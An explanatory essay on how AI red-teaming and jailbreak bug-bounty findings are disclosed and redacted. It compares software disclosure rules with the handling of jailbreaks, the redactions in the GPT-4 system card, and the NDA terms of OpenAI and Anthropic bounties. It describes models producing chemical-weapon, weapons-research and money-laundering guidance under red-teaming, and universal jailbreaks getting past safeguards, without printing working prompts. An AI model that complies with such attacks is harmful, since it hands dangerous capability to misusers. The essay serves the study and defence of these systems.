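# Disclosure rules for AI red-teaming and bug bounty findings, and how to justify redacting dangerous outputs

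## What an adversarial finding is, and why software disclosure rules only partly fit it

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, whose officers played war games with blue pieces for their own side and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use it to find out whether a model will do things they have tried to prevent, and outsiders do the same without being asked.

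An adversarial finding consists of the prompt or method a red-teamer used, the model's output, and the conclusion the red-teamer draws from them. Somebody has to decide who may read it, because the details that help a developer repair a safeguard may also help a criminal get past it. Dangerous output, such as directions for making a weapon, is also a hazard in its own right. AI developers have taken many of their disclosure rules from software security, where researchers and companies developed them over several decades for a rather different kind of flaw.

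### The four parts of a finding

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot to recommend detective novels and has instructed it never to reveal the murderer. A tester finds a wording that makes the chatbot name the murderer in one of the novels. The wording works in forty of her fifty tries. She concludes that the rule does not hold against a reader who sets out to break it.

Her finding has four parts, and the library could publish any of them without the others. The attack is the wording she used, and the output is the murderer's name. The success rate is forty in fifty, which means little unless readers know which version of the chatbot she used and whether she counted a broad hint as a success. The conclusion is her judgment about the rule. The library might publish only the conclusion, include the success rate with it, or describe the general type of attack without giving the words. It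 might also print the whole exchange with the name blacked out. This would be a redaction, which means removing or replacing part of a document before publishing it.

The tester's wording is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give output its safeguards are meant to block. If the same wording also got the chatbot to break its other rules, say by giving out staff phone numbers and readers' borrowing records, it would be a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak exploits a flaw, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a policy, stated or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects of a system. A flaw need not have harmed anyone, whereas the paper uses "incident" for a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. The library therefore has a flaw from the day it switches the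 chatbot on, and an incident when the chatbot spoils a novel for a reader.

### How disclosure works in software

Software disclosure rules start from a concern about timing. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* points out that if a researcher announces a flaw for which no remedy exists, attackers can act on the news but defenders cannot. (CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has brokered such cases since 1988.) The usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a fix or a deadline.

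Coordinated vulnerability disclosure begins with a private report to the vendor, the company that makes the product. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, suggests that the vendor acknowledge the report within two or three business days. The vendor's staff then confirm that the flaw is real, judge its severity and write a fix. The agencies recommend showing the fix to the finder, who can check whether it works. Both sides keep the details to themselves until the fix is ready. Then they publish an advisory, and customers install the fix.

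The advisory normally carries a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog. Vendors, customers and outside researchers use the number to make sure they are discussing the same flaw, and its catalog entry gives the cause and estimated severity. A vendor may reserve the number early and release it with the advisory. CISA and its partners discourage "silent fixes", which repair a flaw without mentioning it, because customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know what it is for.

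A vendor could still stall, so some finders set a deadline. The best-known version is Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. Project Zero, a team of Google researchers who look for flaws in widely used software, gives a vendor 90 days from the report to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install the patch. For example, if the vendor patches on day 47, the details are published on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes that day, unless the vendor can promise one within a 14-day grace period. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to patch it instead of 90.

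Google Project Zero (2019) defends the 90-day deadline from experience. For more than a decade, its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. (The team uses "coordinated disclosure" only for that older practice, while CISA also uses it for arrangements with time frames.) Secrecy also protected users less than it seemed to, because attackers regularly found the same flaws themselves. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws that Project Zero had reported under the 90-day rule.

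Two legal instruments govern what a finder may do in the meantime. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a tester from revealing specified information. CISA and its partners advise vendors against blanket NDAs. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. In the agencies' sample wording, the vendor declares such research authorized and promises that it "will not recommend or pursue legal action".

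### Where jailbreaks depart from the pattern

In April 2023 OpenAI opened a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reports of flaws, but excluded jailbreaks from it. Pringle (2023) wrote in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* that the program turned up 14 flaws within the first 24 hours. In its terms on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it directed people who found them to a separate form. This explanation dates from the launch, as it appears in a news item about the new program, thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*.

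OpenAI has kept to this position. Its CVE assignment policy of November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) adopts most of the software sequence. The company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, asks the finder to keep the flaw confidential while it works on a fix, and then agrees a disclosure date. But the policy covers technical flaws that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data, and it explicitly excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. Most jailbreaks would be excluded anyway, because OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, not to problems on its own servers, where a chatbot's safeguards typically run. Customers have no fix to install, so they do not need a CVE number to track one. Without a number, however, outside researchers and regulators have no standard way to ask whether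 OpenAI has closed a particular jailbreak.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a second public bounty, for safety problems, but again excluded jailbreaks except in occasional private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). It may pay for other flaws case by case if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which makes the 2023 objection a condition of eligibility.

Other companies make a similar distinction. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI-related risks. The policies treated model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, as in scope 90% of the time, but jailbreaking only 27% of the time. Model extraction resembles other theft of company property, which security teams know how to handle.

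Experts disagree about whether developers can fix a jailbreak the way they fix a bug. The basic reason for doubt, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is that data rather than a programmer's logic shapes a machine-learning model, so its flaws are harder to pin down even when they are easy to exploit. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". But Barton-Cooper and Gleave, two researchers who find jailbreaks, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

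Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a fix. The library's engineers could block the tester's wording in an afternoon and train a filter to catch similar wordings, but neither step would prove that no other wording works. They could show that her attack now succeeds in none of fifty tries, so the success rate has to take the place of a software patch. OpenAI already uses success rates to screen incoming reports. In its safety bounty, a report that planted text can hijack one of its AI agents qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time.

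The uncertainty about fixes also makes a disclosure deadline harder to justify. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little, because its reports usually describe one link in a chain and an attacker must do substantial work to build the rest. A jailbreak prompt may need no further work, because anyone who can paste text can use it. It is closer to an exception that Project Zero concedes, flaws that need so little extra effort that opportunists wait for someone to publish them. Project Zero's rule for vendors who decline to fix something fits even worse. It releases the technical details, reasoning that the vendor has declared the flaw not to be a security problem. If a developer had put all jailbreaks out of scope, this rule would leave the finder free to post every one of them, including the worst.

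A technique that works on one developer's model may also work on another's. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal, but a "universal jailbreak" is a technique that works across many forbidden requests, and a technique can have either property without the other. Software flaws can also affect several vendors. Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from several manufacturers, and CERT/CC warns that each additional party or week makes a leak more likely. AI has few established processes for coordinating such cases. Longpre and colleagues found that developers who receive a report do not pass it on by default, so the finder must approach each company separately, using different forms and under different terms. Commenting on a universal jailbreak in May 2026, the disclosure newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) described such findings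 as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

The sharpest difference is that a model's output can still do harm after the model is fixed. The details of a software flaw lose most of their value to an attacker once users have installed a patch, and Project Zero's 30-day wait depends on that. But the murderer's name will still spoil the novel after the library has blocked the wording. Correct instructions for making a weapon likewise stay correct whatever happens to the model that wrote them, and no embargo makes them safe to print. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the developer xAI, now SpaceXAI. The model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he redacted that evidence even in a private message to the company.

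British officials nonetheless think the software model is worth adapting. The National Cyber Security Centre and the country's AI Security Institute examined how far it could apply to AI in the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they judged that bounties for getting past safeguards could reduce risk much as disclosure programs do for ordinary software. Problems arise at publication, but their view seems right for the earlier steps, since a private channel, a prompt reply and a safe harbor do not depend on there being a patch. OpenAI extends its safe harbor to research on model issues that its bounty will not pay for.

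### Who gains and who loses from publication

Five parties have a stake in what comes out.

| Party | Gains from publication | Loses from publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finder | Credit, and public pressure for a repair | Rewards or access, if publishing breaks an agreement; possibly legal protection |
| Developer | Outside help, and a record of repairs to show customers | Reputation, and time to respond if details come out before a fix |
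| Other developers | Warning that their own models may fail in the same way | Any head start over attackers, if they learn of it only when everyone does |
| Public | Grounds for judging whether safeguards work | Safety, if someone acts on the attack or the output |
| Misusers | A working attack until developers block it; a dangerous output for as long as it is accurate | Attacks that they had kept to themselves, once developers know of them |

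These parties need different parts of the finding. Other developers need the attack, which they can receive in private. Users and policymakers can do a lot with just the conclusion and the success rate. Few people need the full output besides the specialists who must judge whether it is accurate and dangerous. Project Zero makes a similar distinction when it argues that announcing that a named product has a flaw gives attackers almost no information, since all complex software has flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise would let NDAs cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but leave researchers free to describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period.

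A conclusion is hard to check without the attack or some record of the output, though, and the people who write conclusions have a stake in them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and look better when the grades are low. Both critics have a stake too. One has reported jailbreaks and been ignored, and the other runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

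Project Zero addresses this problem by publishing the details after the fix. It argues that attackers can work out a flaw by studying the patch, so withholding the details mainly handicaps defenders, who have less time to study it. That argument is weaker when the fix is made on a developer's server, because outsiders have no patch to study and a withheld prompt may stay secret. But someone else may still find the same weakness. Research by one of the two critics found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. When so many attacks are available, withholding one prompt does little to hinder misuse, whereas a dangerous output may be much harder to obtain.

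## What OpenAI redacted in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. It published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) in the same file as a system card, which is a developer's public report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. The card is about sixty pages long and contains about twenty prompts that bring out risky behavior. OpenAI printed many of these exchanges in full, cut words from others, and removed one answer entirely. It published no rule for choosing among these treatments, so readers have to infer one from the examples, if one existed.

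### How OpenAI gathered the examples

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. They looked for harmful behavior in early versions of the model, and testing resumed after OpenAI added safeguards. The acknowledgments name 41 testers, so journalists knew whom they could contact.

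The card compares two versions of the model. GPT-4-early could follow instructions but had minimal safeguards. GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released, had further training to refuse harmful requests. For many prompts, OpenAI printed both answers side by side, with GPT-4-early complying and GPT-4-launch declining.

A prompt that worked only on GPT-4-early was nearly useless to someone intending misuse, because OpenAI did not release that version. But any correct directions in its answers would still work, whichever model wrote them.

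OpenAI also cautions that it cherry-picked the examples to illustrate particular concerns, and that one example cannot show the breadth of a problem. It reports frequencies separately. For instance, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content.

### Five ways of holding something back

Long answers in the body of the card are often cut short, with a pointer to an appendix. Most of these cuts only save space, since the appendix has the rest of the text. The actual redactions and substitutions take five forms.

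| Device | Where OpenAI used it | What the reader still learns | Harm it could have prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder for a chemical's name | A prompt about making a dangerous chemical at home | The kind of request that GPT-4-early would fulfill | Little by itself, since a misuser can supply a name |
| Bracketed note in place of an answer | GPT-4-early's reply to that prompt | That the reply contained steps and chemical schemes | Use of the instructions, if they were accurate |
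| Removal of website names and a phone number | Exchanges on money laundering, gun sales and disinformation | Everything else in the exchange | A quicker route to an illegal seller; unwanted attention for the businesses named |
| Harmless compound as a stand-in | A demonstration in which GPT-4 used chemistry tools | The whole procedure | Exposure of a particular dangerous compound |
| General prose without prompts or answers | Nearly all findings on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons | Broad strengths and weaknesses | Time saved on research for a weapon |

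OpenAI redacted the home-chemistry example most strictly. The bracketed note shows whether GPT-4-early had written a recipe or only generalities, which a plain black bar would have hidden. It doesn't show whether the steps would have worked. OpenAI could have added a chemist's verdict in half a sentence. That would have been the most useful fact about the answer, and it would have helped a misuser very little because the public had no access to GPT-4-early.

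A tester connected GPT-4 to several chemistry programs and asked it to find and buy a compound similar to a leukemia drug. OpenAI published the full run and acknowledged that someone could repeat it to find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Using the leukemia drug as a stand-in showed the method without revealing a dangerous target. That seems reasonable in this case. The example shows how a language model and ordinary software can be riskier together than either is alone, which a general description would convey poorly, and anyone who wanted to copy it would still have to build the tools and choose the compound.

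The weapons findings are harder to assess. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without loss of accuracy. This was an early attempt to measure uplift, which is how much a piece of information helps someone who wants to misuse it, beyond what they could already get. OpenAI judged that the model would be most useful to people without scientific training. It also reported that the answers were often too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained errors, especially when long.

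Here OpenAI withheld more than safety required. It did not say how many questions the testers asked, how many people took part, or how long the research took on average. None of these numbers would help anyone build a weapon, and without them readers cannot judge how significant "several hours" is.

The weapons section does include one exchange, in which GPT-4-launch answers a question about where to find published genetic data on a toxin by pointing to a well-known public database. Above it, OpenAI explains that the information is "available online and insufficiently specific for recreating a dual-use substance" (one with both civilian and weapons uses). This reasoning is sound. Anyone could have gotten the same answer by asking the released model, so redacting it from the report would not have kept the information secret.

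OpenAI does not explain anywhere else in the card why a hazardous example was safe to print, and it gives no general rule for redaction. It comes closest when it remarks that the examples give readers context about the risks, which explains why it included examples but not why it redacted parts of some and not others.

### Testing the cuts for consistency

The explanation above the toxin question implies two tests: whether people can already find the information, and whether it is too vague to act on. OpenAI may not have meant them to apply to the rest of the card, but it offers no others, so they are worth trying on the other examples.

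When asked how to launder money through a particular website, GPT-4-early produced a numbered workflow. OpenAI removed the site's name from the prompt and the answer but printed the workflow. If the workflow was dangerous, removing the name did little to help, especially since the surrounding text describes the site's merchandise closely enough that readers might guess the name. If the workflow was commonplace, the redaction mainly spared a company some embarrassment. That may be a good reason to redact, as it probably was for the phone number in the disinformation example, but OpenAI does not distinguish it from preventing crime.

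OpenAI redacted the answer about buying guns less carefully, removing the names of four websites but leaving in two web addresses. It may have left them in because GPT-4-early had presented what those two sites sold as exempt from some of the usual rules, or somebody may have missed them.

The appendix includes in full GPT-4-early's answer to a request for ways to commit mass murder. The answer more or less passes the second test, because its suggestions are crude and require little special knowledge, and cutting it would probably not have stopped an attack. Still, one line would have been enough to show that GPT-4-early complied, and OpenAI had shown with the chemical example that a bracketed note could replace dangerous text.

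Neither test works for the answers on self-harm and suicide, which OpenAI also printed in full, under a content warning. Such information is easy to find, so printing it gives almost no uplift, but it can still harm a reader in crisis. The warning lets other readers look away but may do little for the person most at risk. These answers were probably the ones most worth redacting, and researchers would have lost almost nothing.

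The card contains two complete prompts that got past the safeguards of GPT-4-launch, the version then being released to the public, and OpenAI describes one of them as among the most effective ways of breaking the model at the time. A software vendor that published a working attack on an unpatched product would defeat the purpose of coordinated disclosure. The model's answers to these prompts were bigoted but not instructive, so they gave a misuser nothing to work with. OpenAI did not discuss the greater risk, which was that the same prompts might unlock answers to other requests. If jailbreaks are as plentiful as later research suggests, publishing two more made little difference, but OpenAI did not make that argument either.

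In a later revision of the card, OpenAI described another gap in the model's refusals and thanked Shane Jones, the software engineer who found it. Jones had already made the gap public, so there was no secret left to protect.

### What OpenAI's researcher and its testers told the public

OpenAI's redactions depended on subject matter more than on danger. The company was strict about weapons of mass destruction and lenient about nearly everything else. The best explanation for the strictness came from outside the system card, in a tweet by Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI research scientist credited with the red teaming on weapons proliferation and national security: "the goal was to balance informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors". Gaulkin (2023) quoted the tweet in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic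 Scientists*, when he noted how few of the card's examples concerned weapons.

The aim Shoker described is reasonable, but people can share it and still disagree about whether to print the money-laundering workflow. They would need to know how much a detail must help a bad actor before it should be withheld from good-faith readers. They would also need to know who those readers are, since a general description may satisfy the public but not a chemist who wants to check OpenAI's assessment.

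Specialists outside OpenAI were mostly not alarmed by what they read. John Burden, who studies the evaluation of AI systems at the University of Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to acquiring such weapons, though he worried about a tool that could shorten that research. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks saw no sign of the scientific steps that lead from acquiring materials to distributing a weapon. Burden also told Gaulkin that he had not seen another developer write whole paragraphs about what it had tried with a real system and what the system could do. But he warned that internal testing can pressure organizations to "shove things under the rug".

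The public had little way to check whether that had happened. None of the testers Gaulkin contacted disclosed details of the specific tests. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had spent about ten hours with the model, told him, "I didn't think it was that scary." Gaulkin also writes that there was no rigorous testing of GPT-4's speed against other methods, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim about search engines, though he may have meant only Kahn's own work. Publishing the numbers OpenAI left out would have resolved this.

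Two weeks later, Andrew White, a chemist and University of Rochester professor on the red team, gave the *Financial Times* a starker account. He said that GPT-4, at his prompting, had proposed a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. He had also given the model access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. *OpenAI’s red team* (Murgia, 2023) called the compound "an entirely new nerve agent".

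In the card, OpenAI reported that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. It also wrote that the leukemia-drug procedure could be repeated to find alternatives to dangerous compounds, and White described doing something close to this. White's account may be compatible with the first passage, which could refer to other testers or to the model without tools, and suggesting a compound is easier than designing one that works. But someone who had read only the card would have thought a dangerous compound was just a possibility, when by White's account GPT-4 had already suggested one.

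The article reported White's conclusion but named no compound and included no prompt, so it gave a criminal very little to use. It might have encouraged somebody to try, but OpenAI had already announced that the procedure could work. His disclosure seems consistent with Shoker's aim, and OpenAI could have made the same disclosure in the card.

According to Murgia, the red team's findings allowed OpenAI to ensure that such results would not appear in the public version. In the card, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that it had reduced risk in many areas the experts identified but that "many risks still remain".

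### Technical details withheld on two grounds at once

In a separate and much larger omission, OpenAI declined to describe in the technical report GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, or training method, or how it assembled the training data. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without indicating which reason applied to which item.

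There is a safety argument for this secrecy. In the system card, OpenAI worries that a race between developers could lower safety standards, and rivals who knew how it had built GPT-4 might have caught up faster. But the secrecy also protects OpenAI's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

*OpenAI* (2024), the company's entry in the transparency index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), quotes OpenAI's sentence to justify scores of zero on the size and sources of the training data, computing power, hardware, energy use and carbon emissions. A carbon figure would be of no use to somebody planning an attack with GPT-4, but it might help a competitor estimate how much computing power OpenAI had used.

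OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety concerns against the scientific value of openness. This is a form of tiered access, in which readers get different amounts of detail according to need and trust.

When a developer cites both safety and competition to justify secrecy, readers have grounds to question its other appeals to safety. That doesn't prove commercial interests influenced the cuts in the system card, and a method for making a dangerous chemical has no obvious value to a rival AI company. But OpenAI could have avoided some of the suspicion by giving a reason for each omission.

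### From examples to scores

As OpenAI's red teaming grew, its system cards relied less on printed exchanges. More than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, contributed to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). More than 400 testers and experts contributed over 5,000 hours of work to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI presents their findings mainly as rates, scores and general descriptions.

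In 2023 OpenAI printed whole answers on subjects like planning violent attacks. Its account of the GPT-5 tests on that subject mentions the testers' tactics in general terms and includes no prompt or answer. Twenty-five testers with backgrounds in defense, intelligence, law enforcement and security questioned GPT-5's reasoning model and an older model, o3, in parallel, without knowing which was which. They rated the GPT-5 model safer 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 63.7% to 66.5%).

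OpenAI reports jailbreaks in a similar way. It inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and measured how often each model avoided unsafe output. The GPT-5 reasoning model did so at least 99.5% of the time in all four categories. For biology, OpenAI reports scores on question sets, at least one of which it has never published. Keeping the questions private also prevents models from memorizing them from the public internet.

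OpenAI also withheld some of its defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. It describes several of them but says the adversarial nature of these attacks keeps it from describing them all. The explanation is brief, but it makes clear that something is missing and why, which the 2023 card seldom did.

The GPT-5 card contains one long example of an attack. Pattern Labs, a security company, had the model break into a simulated network and retrieve a planted secret. The card describes each step and includes an edited excerpt from the model's output. Like the leukemia drug, the simulated network lets readers follow a real method against a harmless target. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the card on whether a monitor can detect misbehavior from a model's written reasoning, and again used aggregate scores.

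Scores avoid most of the redaction problem, since a percentage contains no dangerous text. They also allow comparisons between models, which cherry-picked examples could not support. But readers can no longer see what a failure looks like. One of the GPT-5 models, for instance, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the outputs by hand and judged them to be of low severity, but readers cannot check that judgment. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI printed a reply in which GPT-4-launch partly complied with a request for antisemitic text. OpenAI acknowledged that the reply was "not completely ideal", and readers could judge for themselves whether that description was too mild.

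## Invitation-only bug bounties under non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI decided what to redact from the GPT-4 system card after its testers had finished. In a private bug bounty, the developer makes much of that decision in advance, because testers must sign an NDA before they start and so give up control over what becomes public. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such bounties, and pay tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak that makes a model answer dangerous questions about biology.

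### Anthropic's terms

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic began paying for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others. It offered up to $15,000 for an attack on a safety system it had not yet released. Anthropic planned to start with invited testers and expand the program later, according to *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for attacks on an updated version of the system, again before release (Anthropic, 2025). By March 2026 the top reward had reached $35,000, according to the program's help page, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

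The target also changed, which matters more for disclosure. In the earlier rounds, testers attacked safeguards that were not yet in public use, so a successful jailbreak was of little immediate use to anyone else. Testers now mostly attack the safeguards on Anthropic's latest model, so someone who wanted to misuse the model could use a successful jailbreak the same day.

Anyone may apply at any time, but Anthropic decides whom to admit. It gives each tester free access to the model and a set of harmful questions about biology. To earn the top reward, a tester must find a new technique that gets highly specific answers across the set. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It judges them with an internal rubric, by its "sole criteria and discretion".

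Anthropic has been more open about its criteria elsewhere. By July 2026 it had started a separate bounty for jailbreaks that help with hacking, described in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026) on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal. In that bounty, Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how widely known it is, how easily someone could build it into a tool, and how many new abilities it unlocks. A tester who thinks a grade is too low can at least use criteria like these to dispute it.

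Participants in the biology program may tell people that it exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or the questions, details of the models and safeguards, other participants' names, or anything else about the program. Anthropic gives no end date for this duty. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them, so these terms would not require it to credit the finder of a jailbreak it published.

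The rule is broader than it needs to be in at least one respect. Anthropic also wants participants to report jailbreaks that are already circulating in public, but it doesn't exempt them from its list of things participants may not disclose. Anthropic is unlikely to pursue someone for repeating a public post, but a cautious participant might still avoid discussing a jailbreak that anyone could read about online.

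### OpenAI's rounds

OpenAI started with a round for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that, entered in an empty chat, would get the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. The prizes were $25,000 for the first person to find one and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of biology red-teamers and considered new applicants, who had to send a short summary of their track record and a 150-word plan.

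In September 2025 OpenAI made the same offer for GPT-5, but its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the prompt must not trigger moderation. The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened in April 2026. It had five questions instead of ten, all on biology, and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. OpenAI kept the $25,000 prize but dropped the $10,000 one.

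On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 round into a continuing private program and doubled the main reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. The $50,000 reward is higher than the base rewards OpenAI offered in November 2026 for critical security flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, which went up to $30,000. This suggests that it takes these jailbreaks seriously, although exceptional security flaws could earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

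In each of the first three rounds, the NDA covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. "Findings" seems to include failures, so a tester who found nothing after a month of work may not be free to say so. In July 2026 OpenAI said only that accepted applicants would sign an NDA.

| Term | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets in | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts |
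| What counts as success | One technique that gets detailed answers across a set of harmful biology questions | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge (five questions in the April round) |
| Who judges | Anthropic, by an internal rubric | OpenAI, by criteria it has not set out in the announcement |
| Reward | Up to $35,000, on a sliding scale | $50,000, with smaller awards possible for partial success |
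| What testers may say | That the program exists and that they take part | No list given; earlier NDAs covered every prompt, answer, finding and message |
| For how long | No end date given | No end date given |

The agreements that testers sign may contain an end date, or exceptions, that the companies left out of their public pages.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of problems such as leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples of excluded jailbreaks are ones that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. Biological jailbreaks are harder to dismiss, and OpenAI directs researchers to its private campaigns for those. A researcher with a dangerous biological jailbreak therefore has no obvious way to be paid by OpenAI without signing an NDA.

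OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome of any biology round. It doubled the reward without revealing whether anyone had won the old one. Perhaps nobody had, and it wanted people to try harder. The increase applied to GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, which would have been odd if someone had already won the GPT-5.5 prize, since only the first success could win it. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't apply to the two rounds in 2025.

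### What Anthropic published about its first test

Anthropic has shown that a company can publish a good deal about a private bounty. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the test that followed the 2024 announcement. They were testing classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' queries and Claude's answers, on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, mostly based on scores from another Claude model for effort, skill and ethics. They counted 183 people as active, meaning each had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked at least three.

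The participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared each answer with answers from a model without safety training, and paid for those that scored at least half as high. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit a report once.

They sent in 113 reports, and none had passing answers to all ten questions. Nine had passing answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had passing answers to more than five questions, and the best participant reached six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

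The researchers also published several facts that make the result look less impressive. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for real use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post for general readers, says that the system refused too many harmless queries but doesn't give this figure. Both accounts put the testing at over 3,000 hours, the low end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warned that even the low end might be too high, because they had calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours.

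One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had set up the test, which let a small amount of text through after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues explained the mistake in their paper and used it to argue that companies should test the setup as well as the classifiers. Under the 2026 terms, a participant who found that mistake would need Anthropic's permission to disclose it.

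Sharma and colleagues published how many questions the reports passed on, and not just the fact that nobody had cleared all ten, so readers can apply a different standard from Anthropic's. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, and thought a partial one would also matter. If he is right, the nine reports that passed on more than six questions are more worrying than the headline "no universal jailbreak" suggests, because a misuser may need only a few answers, or may combine several jailbreaks.

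They withheld less than an NDA would have allowed. They described successful attacks mainly by type and omitted some details of the classifiers "to preserve system security", which is a short but adequate reason. They also printed one of the questions in an appendix, along with two participants' answers and an answer from the unguarded model with some words replaced by rows of X's.

Those X's are harder to explain, because Sharma and colleagues described the ten questions as "non-infohazardous". An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, so the answers should have been fairly safe to print. Either the X's removed nothing dangerous or the description was too generous. Perhaps the researchers thought the answers were safe enough for vetted testers but wanted to be more careful in a public paper, which would be reasonable.

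The X's also weaken the excerpts as evidence. The researchers argued that even high-scoring answers were less useful than the unguarded model's, because participants had earned points for relevant words without getting workable instructions. A chemist would need to compare specifics to check this, and many are missing. But the X's show where specific details were removed, which OpenAI's bracketed note in the GPT-4 card did not.

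Anthropic has continued to publish totals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that HackerOne again supported the work when testers attacked a later version of the classifiers. Anthropic reported in a post that these testers had spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. It also wrote there that a bounty on the first classifiers had turned up one universal jailbreak. This fits a public challenge that Anthropic held in February 2025, not the private test, and a reader who had seen only the later post could easily confuse the two.

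### Which parts need to stay secret

The reasons for secrecy are much stronger for some parts of a finding than for others, though an NDA that covers everything is simple to write and enforce.

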